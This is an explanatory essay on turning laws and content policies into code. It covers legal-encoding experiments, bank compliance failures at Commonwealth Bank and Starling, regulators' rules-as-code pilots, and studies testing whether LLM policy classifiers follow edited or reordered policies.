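The speed-limit programmers' lack of legal training might explain the spread. In late 2020, three research assistants with legal training encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act, in an experiment that Alice Witt presented the next year at a conference on AI and law. They worked alone in the first week. At the start of the second, they met for two hours to agree on the basic statements their rules would use, such as "the work is a literary work", and then each wrote the rules alone again.

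The researchers compared the coders in pairs, dividing the number of items two coders had in common by the average number of items in their two files. They did this first with the files as written, then again after standardising tenses and the style of names and removing words such as "the". *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), which reports a later experiment on the same act, gives the results.

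| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statements, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Basic statements, after clean-up | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Whole rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Whole rules, after clean-up | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on terms seems to have helped a good deal, although the coders worked on different sections of the act in the two weeks, which may explain some of the increase. More than 60% of the rules still differed in the second week, even though the three coders had worked together before and had just spent two hours agreeing on terms.

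How much this matters depends on what the differences were. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173 objected that the researchers had compared the programs' text, not their behaviour. In the language the coders used, "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. Both versions always give the same answer, but a text comparison counts them as different. Programs that look almost the same can also give different results, as with `>` and `>=` in the cash reporting check. The blogger proposes that a team first choose a target interpretation, then write down how the program should behave in particular cases, and test every version against those cases.

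In the later experiment, two groups of four law students encoded sections of the same act. When they worked independently, 18% of the groups' rules matched as written. The researchers then matched by hand the rules that differed in wording but had the same meaning, which raised the figure to 37.5%. So about half of the rules that agreed in meaning were worded differently, much as gauntlet173 suspected, but well over half of all the rules still didn't match.

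On other sections, where the students had training and the researchers monitored their work, 87% of the rules matched as written and 97% matched in meaning. The large difference between sections is probably due more to the supervision than to the clarity of the act. These percentages also measure only whether the groups agreed, and groups can agree because they learned the same mistake from the same teacher.

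Some of the first three coders' differences fell in between. The act allows fair use of a work for "research or study". One coder made this a single condition, and another split it into several. The two versions give the same result if the person who enters the facts knows that either purpose is enough. If that person takes the phrase to mean academic research, the single condition gives the wrong answer for a man studying for a driving test, while the split version gives the right one. Test cases that started with the condition already marked true or false would miss this difference.

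Someone also has to choose the target interpretation, because the wording of a rule can allow several. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) cites a two-sentence legal provision in which earlier researchers found 48 possible readings. The cause was its syntax, since English has no brackets to mark how much of a sentence an "and", an "or" or an "unless" covers. The number is high because ambiguities multiply. Four places with two readings each and one place with three give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48. A content policy can easily have the same defect. In "do not post photographs or videos of children that show where they live", the last five words may apply to both the photographs and the videos, or only to the videos.

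Human readers dismiss most such readings at once because they know what the sentence is for. Burdon and colleagues, who encoded an Australian law on the design and sale of financial products, argue that coders should do this deliberately, by consulting the law's purpose and the regulator's guidance as well as the law's text. They criticise projects that adopt a plain reading without considering any other. A classifier that receives only the policy's text is in a similar position to the coders on those projects. A moderator may have spent weeks hearing why the company wrote each rule, but the model has to infer the purpose from the text and its training.

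### Adding a lawyer to the team

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested the common advice that legal software should automate only the clear parts of the law and that the team building it should include a legal expert. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

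The excerpt contains a rule and a standard. The rule lists three kinds of debt that survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. A court considers each debt separately, and nobody disputes this. The standard is an exception for student loans whose repayment would cause "undue hardship", and courts apply it in two ways. Most require the debtor to prove that she can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will probably last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. The others weigh all the relevant circumstances.

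Thirteen of the fifteen tools got the undisputed part wrong.

| | Teams without a law student | Teams with one |
|---|---|---|
| Advised correctly on all three kinds of debt | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| Gave wrong or incomplete advice | 8 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Some teams thought a person who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. Two of the computer scientists found this odd but decided it was what the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned that she might get relief from those loans.

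The law students usually understood the excerpt. The errors arose when they passed their understanding on to their partners, mostly as an outline or a flowchart that didn't cover people with several kinds of debt. The partners generally treated the outline as the authority on the design, but in at least one team the programmer also added and removed steps. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student read court decisions aloud and asked what each program file did, and the computer scientist asked about the law.

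None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the user to work out what it meant. Two took a definition from disability law, where the phrase refers to an employer's burden rather than a debtor's. One left out the undue hardship exception, so its tool told everyone with student loans that they had no chance.

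All six law students noticed the ambiguity in the test, and five resolved it by making the test stricter than the courts do. They thought a computer needed sharp categories, so several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors a television or a pet.

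These teams wanted a test that a program could apply, and the nearest one happened to be less generous, though they did not intend to be harsh. Escher and colleagues think it is worth investigating whether encoding law generally makes it less generous. Five teams' readings of one phrase are too little evidence to answer that, but a compliance officer who replaces a standard with a number should at least check who would be worse off.

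The sixth law student refused to put a test for hardship into the tool and had it refer users to a lawyer. This is escalation, which means passing a case that the software can't settle to a person who can. But no mixed team got both the hardship test and the debts right. This team's tool mishandled the three kinds of debt, and the one mixed team that handled them correctly was among the five that tightened the hardship test.

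The participants could not see these faults. Fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were. The experiment lasted at most five hours and involved students and recent graduates, so a bank with professional testers should do better. But the teams also did badly on the clear part of the law, which undermines the idea that software errors come mainly from vague law.

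### Five models and fifty-six principles

A policy-conditioned classifier doesn't rely on a programmer who could misread a flowchart, but somebody or something must still decide what the policy's words mean, and different models may decide differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, measured how often models disagree.

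The researchers took 56 principles from a list that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its chatbot Claude, and rephrased them as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They then asked five language models whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with people complied with each principle. Each model had to answer yes or no, with a confidence score but no explanation. Two were from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama, and each had between 27 and 70 billion parameters.

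He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, a quantity from information theory. For yes-or-no answers the formula is:

```
H = −(p_yes × log2 p_yes + p_no × log2 p_no)
```

Here `p_yes` is the share of judges who answer yes and `p_no` the share who answer no. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. If three answer yes and two answer no, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

```
H = −(0.6 × log2 0.6 + 0.4 × log2 0.4)
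  = 0.442 + 0.529
  = 0.97 bits
```

A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, the most that five judges can reach. An even split would give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, but five judges can't divide evenly.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often on a requirement to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment and protection against discrimination", where they were not unanimous in 94% of conversations. The average entropy for this principle was 0.81 bits, which implies that they split three to two in about half of the conversations. Even on a requirement to respect freedom of thought, which was among the principles with the least disagreement, they disagreed in 21% of conversations.

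The wording of the equality principle probably explains much of this. Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to sort a spreadsheet. The answer doesn't recognise a right to equality, so a judge who reads the principle literally would mark it as a violation, while one who considers the principle's purpose would let it pass. The principle includes no instructions for judging conversations unrelated to equality, which are common in ordinary chatbot traffic.

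The study's figures suggest that even thorough testing of a single model can miss such problems. In a separate test, the researchers told one Qwen model to read each principle in twelve different ways, some literal and some guided by purpose. Its verdicts on the equality principle hardly changed, and the entropy across its readings never exceeded 0.03 bits. The five models disagreed most about this principle, yet it was among the most stable within one of them. If a platform runs one classifier repeatedly and always gets the same label, the classifier is consistent, but the policy may still be unclear.

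### Telling the models how to read

The twelve ways of reading came from the canons of interpretation that American courts use. One canon, for example, is to treat a list as complete and add nothing to it, and another is to give every word some effect. He and colleagues added one canon at a time to the judges' instructions and tested this on the five principles with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy among the five judges.

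| Principle | No instruction | Best of the twelve | Worst of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The right instruction cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no single instruction was best for all five principles, and a poor choice could slightly increase disagreement. For example, the instruction not to stretch a principle beyond its wording was one of the better ones for the principle on assumptions about the user but the worst for the one on human control. A policy team would therefore have to test instructions separately for each rule. Without an instruction, the models tended to read most principles broadly and a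 few narrowly, so leaving instructions out also favours certain readings.

The researchers also had a small model rewrite principles to reduce disagreement. For five of them, entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits. These figures come from the single Qwen model under its twelve ways of reading, not from the panel of five. The equality principle was stable by that measure but still divided the panel, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

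A rewrite can also produce agreement by changing the rule. In one version of the method, the rewriting model received three difficult conversations along with each principle. It turned a requirement to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which is easy to check. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and a majority thought the meaning had survived for only one of the five principles. A second version, which used reinforcement learning and penalised large edits, did much better. When the researchers trained it on all five principles together, a majority accepted each rewrite.

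Even an accepted rewrite can change what a rule allows. For example, "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became "Your response must not promote or condone torture" (both wordings went on to cover slavery and cruelty). A neutral account of medieval torture arguably violates the old wording but not the new one. The new rule is probably better, and it also allows the spreadsheet answer. But it is a different rule, just as the poverty line was a different test from undue hardship, so someone responsible for the policy should decide whether to adopt it.

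The exact rates of disagreement probably don't apply to commercial moderation. Most of the principles are far more abstract than a ban on selling prescription medicines, and many require a virtue, whereas a content policy would forbid an act. A principle such as "desire only humanity's benefit" would surely fail the agreement test that CoPE's developers set for their training policies. The judges were also mid-sized, general models from 2025 or earlier, not specially trained to follow policies. Newer or specialised models may agree more often, but that might be because they have learned to interpret policies in the same way, which may or may not be how the policy's author meant them.

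### Definitions, examples and escalation

A classifier removes the encoding step, including the outlines and flowcharts that went wrong in the bankruptcy experiment. But encoding also made the interpretation visible. The researchers could compare three copyright files and see that one coder had joined "research" to "study". An auditor can find the poverty line in the bankruptcy tool and ask who chose it. A classifier's interpretation is somewhere in its parameters, and a platform can only infer it from the verdicts.

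A model may also interpret the same term differently from case to case. A program with the wrong definition of hardship makes the same mistake for every debtor, so one correction fixes them all. But He and colleagues warn that a model could take "harm" to mean physical injury in one case and damage to a reputation in the next, even though the rule hasn't changed.

Three habits from compliance work help with this, and the simplest is to define terms. A language model could make the same mistake as the teams that took "undue hardship" from disability law, because its training text contains disability law, bankruptcy law and many casual uses of the phrase. A policy that bans posting home addresses could add that an address counts as a business address if its owner currently advertises it to customers, even if she lives there. That would settle the piano teacher's case, but it would still be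 unclear how to treat a retired teacher whose old advertisement is still online. Policy teams will keep finding cases like this.

Worked examples, like those in FinCEN's guidance on cash reports, can show a model where a content policy's boundaries are in a way that a definition can't. They can also serve as the test cases that gauntlet173 recommended, provided that the team keeps some of them out of the policy text. A correct verdict proves little if the policy already gives the model the answer. The song is a warning against taking this approach too far. A team that rewrites its policy after every hard case may end up with a rule that fits those cases and few others.

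It is harder to escalate unclear cases to a person with a classifier than at a bank. The copyright coders put an asterisk beside any term that needed human interpretation, and the sixth law student wrote "see a lawyer" into the design. Both knew in advance which terms were unclear. A classifier returns a label whether or not the case is clear. Its probability score does little to identify unclear cases if the model reasons first, because the scores then cluster near 0 and 1.

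A platform can also allow a third label for cases that the policy doesn't settle, and define in the policy which cases get it, much as a bank's procedures list the questions that a teller must refer to a supervisor. Another option is to run several different models and have a person review the posts on which they disagree. If the models disagree on 5% of 10,000 posts, reviewers receive 500 extra posts, compared with only 288 that the classifier flagged in the earlier made-up example. This method also misses errors that all the models share. If every model learned from American text that amoxicillin needs a prescription, they will all flag a listing from a country where it doesn't.

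Disagreement between models may therefore be more useful to the policy's author than to the reviewers. If the models split on a few unrelated posts, those posts are probably unusual. If forty split verdicts involve people who work from home, the definition of a home address needs another sentence. The platform then has to decide who may write that sentence. In a bank, that question would go to the compliance department and ultimately to the regulator or a court.

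## Rule changes in compliance systems

After the responsible authority changes a rule, a bank still has to update its software. For example, a bill in Congress would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000. A programmer could change that number in a minute, but most of the work would be in other parts of the update.

First, someone has to learn that the law is changing and tell the people who run the affected systems. The next step is an impact analysis, a search for everything that depends on the old rule. The $10,000 figure probably also appears in the tellers' instructions and in the monitoring checks that look for customers who keep their deposits just below the limit. If the limit rises, those customers may start depositing $28,000 at a time, and a check that looks for deposits of $9,500 will miss them.

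The new logic needs an effective date. Suppose the higher limit begins on a Monday. Cash that a customer pays in on the Saturday before counts toward Monday's business day, so the bank has to find out which limit applies. It can't simply delete the old number either. If it discovers in June that it missed a $12,000 deposit from before the change, it will probably still owe the government a report. The program therefore has to choose the limit by date:

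```
limit(day) = 10,000 dollars, if day is before the effective date
             30,000 dollars, otherwise
```

Testers then run regression tests, which rerun stored cases with known answers to catch results that changed by mistake. Before that, someone who understands the law has to update the expected answers for cases whose results should change. For example, two deposits that total $11,000 need a report under the old limit but not under the new one. After the release, the bank may also have to review past cases if the old version was wrong.

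### A new transaction code at Commonwealth Bank

In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia installed the first of its Intelligent Deposit Machines, which count cash and credit it to an account immediately. Australian law gives a bank ten business days to report a cash transaction of A$10,000 or more, so the correct operator is `>=` rather than the `>` of the American rule. The agreed statement of facts attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) describes software that searched for the two transaction codes that marked cash deposits at the machines, 5022 and 4013, and created a report whenever the cash reached the threshold. The process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

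In June 2012, staff learned that an error message was appearing in online banking after some cash deposits. The bank introduced a third code, 5000, in November to get rid of the message, but nobody added the new code to the search. Over nearly three years, the bank failed to report 53,506 deposits on time, worth A$624.7 million in total.

The fault began with a repair to a customer website, while the reporting law and the code that applied it stayed the same. A bank that reviews its checks only when a regulator announces something would therefore have missed it. Rerunning the launch tests might also have missed it if the testers had used stored records with the codes 5022 and 4013, which would still have produced correct reports. A test that began with depositing A$10,000 in cash at a machine would have revealed the fault.

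The bank would have had little warning from its overall figures. Late reports were only 2.3% of the roughly 2.3 million cash reports it filed over the period, but about 95% of those due from the deposit machines. The bank also had only 58 machines in November 2012, so probably nobody would have seen a sudden drop in reports. The gap grew as customers used the machines more, which accepted about A$5.8 billion in the first half of 2016.

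AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, found the problem in August 2015. Commonwealth Bank had mentioned two large cash deposits in a suspicious activity report, but AUSTRAC couldn't find the cash reports that should have accompanied them. The bank corrected the search and filed the missing reports by late September. By then many were of little use to the police, who can't easily trace money that moved years earlier. Of the late reports, 1,656 concerned money laundering syndicates under police investigation or accounts connected with those investigations.

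A second fault affected the bank's monitoring for suspicious activity. In October 2012, the bank merged data from two systems, and the field that marked an account as personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. Much simplified, the monitoring logic may have looked like this:

```
if account_type = "personal":   apply the personal rules
if account_type = "commercial": apply the commercial rules
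```

Neither line handles an account with a blank type, and the program doesn't crash or report an error. A third line that sent any other value to an engineer would have exposed the fault on the first day. The bank noticed the fault in June 2014 and stopped new blanks from appearing by September. It took another 13 months to fill in the field for all the affected accounts, and nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored.

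The bank also reported suspicious activity late or not at all on 149 occasions, and in 138 of these its staff had misunderstood what the law required. For example, they thought they didn't need to report a customer again if they had reported similar activity on the same account within three months. These cases were far fewer than the 53,506 late cash reports, but each involved an actual suspicion, while most of the cash reports probably concerned ordinary deposits.

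The Federal Court of Australia approved a penalty of A$700 million in *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018). The penalty covered all these failures and others, including the bank's failure to assess the risk of money laundering before it installed the machines.

### Thirty-nine names out of 3,088

Sanctions lists change much more often than most laws. The UK Treasury's sanctions office aims to add new names to its list within one working day, and banks then have to check their customers against it. Starling, a British app-based bank, ran this check only once every 14 days. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), it had used that interval since it was much smaller. A customer added to the list the day after a check could therefore have kept using their account for almost two weeks before the next one.

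From July 2017, a wrong setting in Starling's screening software limited its checks to people on the sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residence. When Starling found the fault in January 2023, it had been checking individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or about 1.3%, so even excellent name matching would have missed nearly everyone on it.

Starling had no record of ever testing the screening system's settings. It also didn't track how many alerts the system produced, which would have revealed the fault. From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, the system raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers. When the bank corrected the setting and rechecked its 3.5 million active customers, it got about 48,000 alerts in two weeks. Most alerts of this sort are false matches, but a bank of that size should have found it odd to get none.

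In March 2021, the FCA told Starling that the bank was checking customers only against listed people known to live in or have links to the UK, contrary to its written policy. Starling had accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to Britain without the authorities knowing. The policy required screening against British, European, UN and American lists, so anyone who read only the policy would have thought the bank was well protected.

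Starling took longer to review past payments than to review customers. It checked nearly four million payments from 2017 to 2023, generating 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. Between May 2023 and September 2024, when this work was done, the bank identified possible sanctions breaches. It also found that at least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

Starling's other failure was at the notice stage. In September 2021, the FCA barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls. Senior managers knew about the restriction, but nobody told the engineers who had to change the software. The bank's internal auditors didn't learn of it until late 2022. Starling opened 54,359 accounts in breach of the restriction and didn't go a month without a new breach until 2024. The fine of almost £29 million covered both this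 failure and the one in sanctions screening.

### When the regulator's check is wrong

An automatic compliance check is sometimes wrong, even when the regulator wrote it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets standards for the data that EU banks send to their supervisors, and it publishes validation rules that test whether the figures are consistent. For example, a rule might require a bank's total loans to equal the sum of its loans to households and to companies. If a new form adds a third kind of borrower and nobody updates the rule, the software will reject correct reports.

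Every quarter the EBA publishes a list of rules it has deactivated because they are inaccurate or cause technical problems. The 26 June list (EBA, 2026) also includes rules it has reactivated and rules whose severity it has changed. The EBA tells national supervisors not to formally validate data against the deactivated rules. The practice is at least ten years old, since Mondo Visione's *EBA Issues Revised List Of ITS Validation Rules* (2016) reproduces a notice in nearly the same words. So even an authority that knows exactly what its reporting standard means has to keep correcting the code that checks data against it.

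Switching off a check is a quick and fairly safe repair because it doesn't change what banks have to report. The EBA now also supplies update scripts with each list so that everyone can make the same correction in their systems. Removing a rule from a content policy can have wider effects. If the classifier receives the whole policy at once, deleting the faulty sentence changes the text it receives with every post, and in Spotify's experiment even a change of punctuation altered some verdicts. If the platform judges one rule at a time, it can stop running the faulty rule.

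### Publishing the rule as code

A regulator could translate a rule into software once for all banks, instead of leaving each bank to do it. The FCA and the Bank of England tried this in 2018 in a six-month pilot with six financial firms. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes a prototype for two rules. One allows no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sells to exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The other requires a bank to hold core capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

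Lawyers and other specialists worked with engineers to write the rules in JavaScript. The regulator's computer then sent the code to the firms' computers over a shared ledger, and the code ran on the firms' data and returned the result. The data were synthetic and already in a standard format, so the prototype avoided the kind of problem that Commonwealth Bank had failed to overcome.

Both rules are numerical, but the team still had the same problems as with cash reporting. Instructions were spread over many documents, and a person had to fill gaps. The team also tried writing regulation in a simplified language that a computer could convert into code. They managed this for small parts of the rules but ran out of time to add the generated code to the prototype.

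In a second phase in 2019, the team looked at more kinds of report. In six weeks, they built a data model that described ten mortgage reports with 160 definitions instead of 860, although no firm had used it on live data. Accounting reports were harder because some terms had no unambiguous translation into code, and firms often adjust the totals by hand, which a central program can't reproduce.

The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* also estimated the cost of such reporting. Large mortgage lenders spent an average of about £450,000 a year on staff to produce their mortgage reports and another £700,000 on changes to them. Only about a fifth of the cost of change went on interpretation, which included turning the legal text into technical requirements. About a quarter went on finding and combining the data, and about 40% on producing the report. These averages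 are rough because they come from a handful of firms and leave out the cost of the technology.

Testing can add a lot of work to a rule change when one system serves several regulators. The firms that reported on derivatives did so in an average of seven jurisdictions. When they changed the system for one regulator, they had to retest it for all the others.

The team then estimated a large lender's annual costs if the regulator published its mortgage reporting rules as code and a central body ran them.

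| Annual cost | Current system | Rules published as code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | £170,000 | £60,000 |
| Data preparation | £320,000 | £330,000 |
| Report production | £440,000 | £220,000 |
| Communication | £70,000 | £30,000 |
| Queries | £140,000 | £110,000 |
| Share of the central body | none | £361,000 |
| Total, as the team gave it | £1,140,000 | £1,118,000 |

Publishing the code would cut the cost of interpretation by almost two-thirds, but data preparation would cost slightly more. Each firm would still have to find the right figures in its old systems and convert them to the common format. The saving on report production comes mostly from moving that work to the central body, which the firms would have to fund. In this scenario, a lender would still be £457,000 worse off after ten years.

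The case improved when the team changed its assumptions. The lender would recover its costs by the third year if it reused existing data standards, or by the fourth if there were a single £3 million rule change soon after launch. The rule change helps because published code saves the most when rules change. A regulator that rarely changes its reports would have little reason to build such a system.

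The FCA and the Bank of England then commissioned a review from PA Consulting, which advised them to start with a dictionary that precisely defines the terms in the rulebook and to wait before committing to a method for turning rules into code. The two regulators continued their work separately in 2020. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* describes the Bank's part in the second phase as concluded. In January 2026, the FCA's project page, *Digital regulatory reporting*, still listed a third phase as current. That phase concentrates on common data definitions, with machine-executable rules as an eventual aim.

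### FINRA's forty rules

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, chose the smaller task of making its rules easier to find. In October 2022, it announced that it had tagged its 40 most frequently viewed rules with terms from a standard list and built a prototype search tool. Firms can also load the tagged text into their own compliance systems. A tag helps a firm find the rules on, say, customer accounts, but it doesn't contain instructions a computer could use to apply them. FINRA could therefore tag even its rule on "standards of commercial honor", which nobody could turn into an automatic test.

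FINRA asked for comments and planned to decide afterwards whether to tag the rest of the rulebook, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Reviews Comments on Machine-Readable Rulebook* (2023). FINRA simplified the list of terms in November 2024. As of January 2026, it still called the tool a prototype, and the tool still covered 40 rules. FINRA expected to offer a feed that would automatically tell firms' systems when a rule changes. This would help with the notice step, but a firm would still have to tell the right engineers, which Starling failed to do.

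### Editing a content policy

A platform that uses a policy-conditioned classifier can skip the encoding step. If the online marketplace bans contact lenses at noon, it can send the new policy to the classifier with the next listing. The platform has to test separately whether the edit changes the verdicts as intended. Several of the banks' failures could still occur, even with a perfect classifier.

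For example, suppose the marketplace introduces video listings and its engineers store the captions in a new place. If the program that sends listings to the classifier doesn't read from there, sellers can offer anything in a caption. The classifier's measured accuracy won't fall, because nobody measures it on text it never receives. To find the gap, the marketplace could count how many listings of each type users create and how many reach the classifier. It could also submit a forbidden test listing through the ordinary form every day, the equivalent of putting A$10,000 into the deposit machine. And if the classifier flags nothing in Portuguese for seven months, someone should find out why before concluding that the Portuguese listings all follow the rules.

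The marketplace also has to decide what to do about old listings. Capital One's ADAGUARD takes 7.5 seconds on average, and at that speed, checking 3.5 million listings one after another would take about 304 days. A hundred copies of the model could finish in about three days. The marketplace may want to remove the contact lens listings it finds this way, but it shouldn't penalise sellers whose listings were allowed when they posted them. It therefore has to keep the old policy and the date of the change, just as the bank keeps its old $10,000 limit. An auditor may ask for both the policy and the date.

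Releasing the new version is easier for the marketplace than for a bank. The British pilot's cost estimates assumed that firms would run their old and new reporting systems side by side for a year. A marketplace could run both versions of its policy on a day's listings and have a person read only those that received different labels. After a ban on contact lenses, most of those listings should be for contact lenses. If no contact lens listings changed labels, either nobody was selling them that day or the new sentence had no effect.

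## Whether editing the policy changes the classifier's verdicts

If a bank's programmer deletes the step that adds deposits together, the program stops adding them for every customer from the next run. Policy-conditioned classifiers are meant to give a company the same control when it edits the text of its policy. But the model has also learned from its training what people usually forbid, and it may keep applying a rule after the company deletes it.

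Most policies ban things that most people consider harmful, so a model that ignored the policy and flagged whatever looked harmful would still get many answers right. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that editing the policy would change the model's verdicts. A counterfactual policy test checks this by changing the policy, keeping the content fixed and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should.

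### One listing under six policies

Suppose the online marketplace has four rules.

```
1. Do not offer prescription medicines for sale or exchange.
2. Do not offer contact lenses for sale or exchange.
3. Do not ask buyers to pay outside the marketplace.
4. Do not sell tickets for more than their face value.
```

The earlier listing for an unopened box of amoxicillin at $15 breaks rule 1 and no other.

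| Version of the policy | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| All four rules | Violation |
| Rule 1 deleted | No violation |
| Rule 1 kept, with an exception for unopened boxes | No violation |
| Rule 3 deleted | Violation |
| The four rules in reverse order | Violation |
| Rule 1 reworded with the same meaning | Violation |

Deleting rule 1 is the most revealing edit because the listing still looks like something a marketplace should ban. Selling antibiotics this way may also be illegal, but the classifier's job is to report whether this policy forbids it. If the classifier still flags the listing, its earlier verdict was right but may not have depended much on rule 1. The last three versions test for the opposite fault, in which the verdict changes after edits that shouldn't affect it.

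### Deleting only the broken rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) ran the deletion test on three models. Two were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general model, one of which reasons before it answers. The third was DynaGuard-8B, a larger model trained specifically to apply policies written by users.

The researchers first removed the whole policy. All three models then called almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%, so the models made some use of the policy. Next, the researchers removed only the rule or rules that each item broke, which should have made every one of these items safe.

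| Model | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard, the model trained specifically for this task, did worst. It flagged hardly anything when given no rules, but usually kept its verdict when given rules that no longer covered the item. Perhaps any list of rules prompts it to check for harm, and its training then determines what counts as harm.

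Some of the "wrong" verdicts may have been defensible. If a policy also bans "illegal goods", the amoxicillin listing could still break it even without rule 1. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning changed 82% of its verdicts, so overlapping rules probably don't explain most of DynaGuard's failures.

The ranking is weak evidence of which model would moderate best. Judging by the published scores, Qwen3-4B without reasoning caught at most about 30% of violations on another test in the same paper. A classifier that called everything safe would give the right answer after every deletion. A fair test therefore has to count only the items that the model flagged under the original policy, and include some edits that should turn a safe item into a violation.

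### Changing the order of the rules

Li and colleagues also gave the models the same rules in the original order, in reverse and in random order.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order | Items with the same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
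| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points, the largest drop. It was still more consistent than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, so the evidence against it is weaker here than in the deletion test. GuardReasoner-3B, a model built for safety reasoning, became more accurate when the order changed, though about a third of its verdicts depended on the order. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B kept almost the same accuracy, but about one in nine of its verdicts changed. As in Spotify's experiment with punctuation, a team that checked only the average would have missed these changes.

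(The paper also treats the large standard deviations of the consistency scores as a sign of arbitrary verdicts. They add no information. Any yes-or-no measure with an average of 79.6% has a standard deviation of about 40 points, which is the figure the paper gives.)

### Why special training might make it worse

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned ideas of harm and on the positions of the rules. They argue that special training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about a policy. This could happen if most harmful items in training came with a rule that banned them, because the model could then learn to recognise the items without using the rule. Testing the idea properly would require comparing DynaGuard with the model its developers started from.

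Research on images gives the explanation some support. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained under one safety policy do much worse under others and can lose some of their general ability to follow instructions. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, labels the same images under five policies. The strictest bans any picture of a kiss, and the most permissive allows everything in the set, including images of self-harm. These strange policies are useful because common sense gives the wrong answer under them. When another team ran the benchmark, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7, while six existing safety models scored between 27.5 and 45.6.

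*LPG* addresses this problem with a new model of the same name. The model must give the number of the rule that an item breaks, so it can't just answer "unsafe". To avoid training it on the same list of rules twice, its developers drew four to ten rules for each example, shuffled them and sometimes mixed in rules from another source. To save time, the model reasons in ten internal steps instead of writing out its reasoning.

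The paper tests LPG on DynaBench, DynaGuard's accompanying benchmark, after shuffling half of the policies and removing the broken rules from 30% of the violations. The four-billion-parameter DynaGuard fell from 71.8% accuracy on the original test to 59.5% on the altered one, while LPG, which is the same size, fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%. The larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the altered test, close to LPG's score. The paper doesn't give LPG's own result on the deletion test, which would have been the most direct evidence that the remedy works.

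Li and colleagues were presenting a rival to DynaGuard, and the models in their deletion and reordering tests had at most eight billion parameters. On a separate benchmark of rules for AI agents that use websites, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an F1 of 87.8%, while LPG had 77.9%. The failures of small models may therefore be weak evidence about large ones.

### Larger models on paired policies

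*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested some larger models on images instead of text. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 28 policies, combined into 2,000 test cases. A policy for medical education might allow nudity that a policy for a family website forbids. All but three of the images are acceptable under at least one combination of policies and a violation under another.

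The main score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gets both verdicts right. Each pair has one image and two policies that require opposite verdicts. A model that never changes its verdict when the policy changes will get half the verdicts right but score zero. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score about 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
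| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% |
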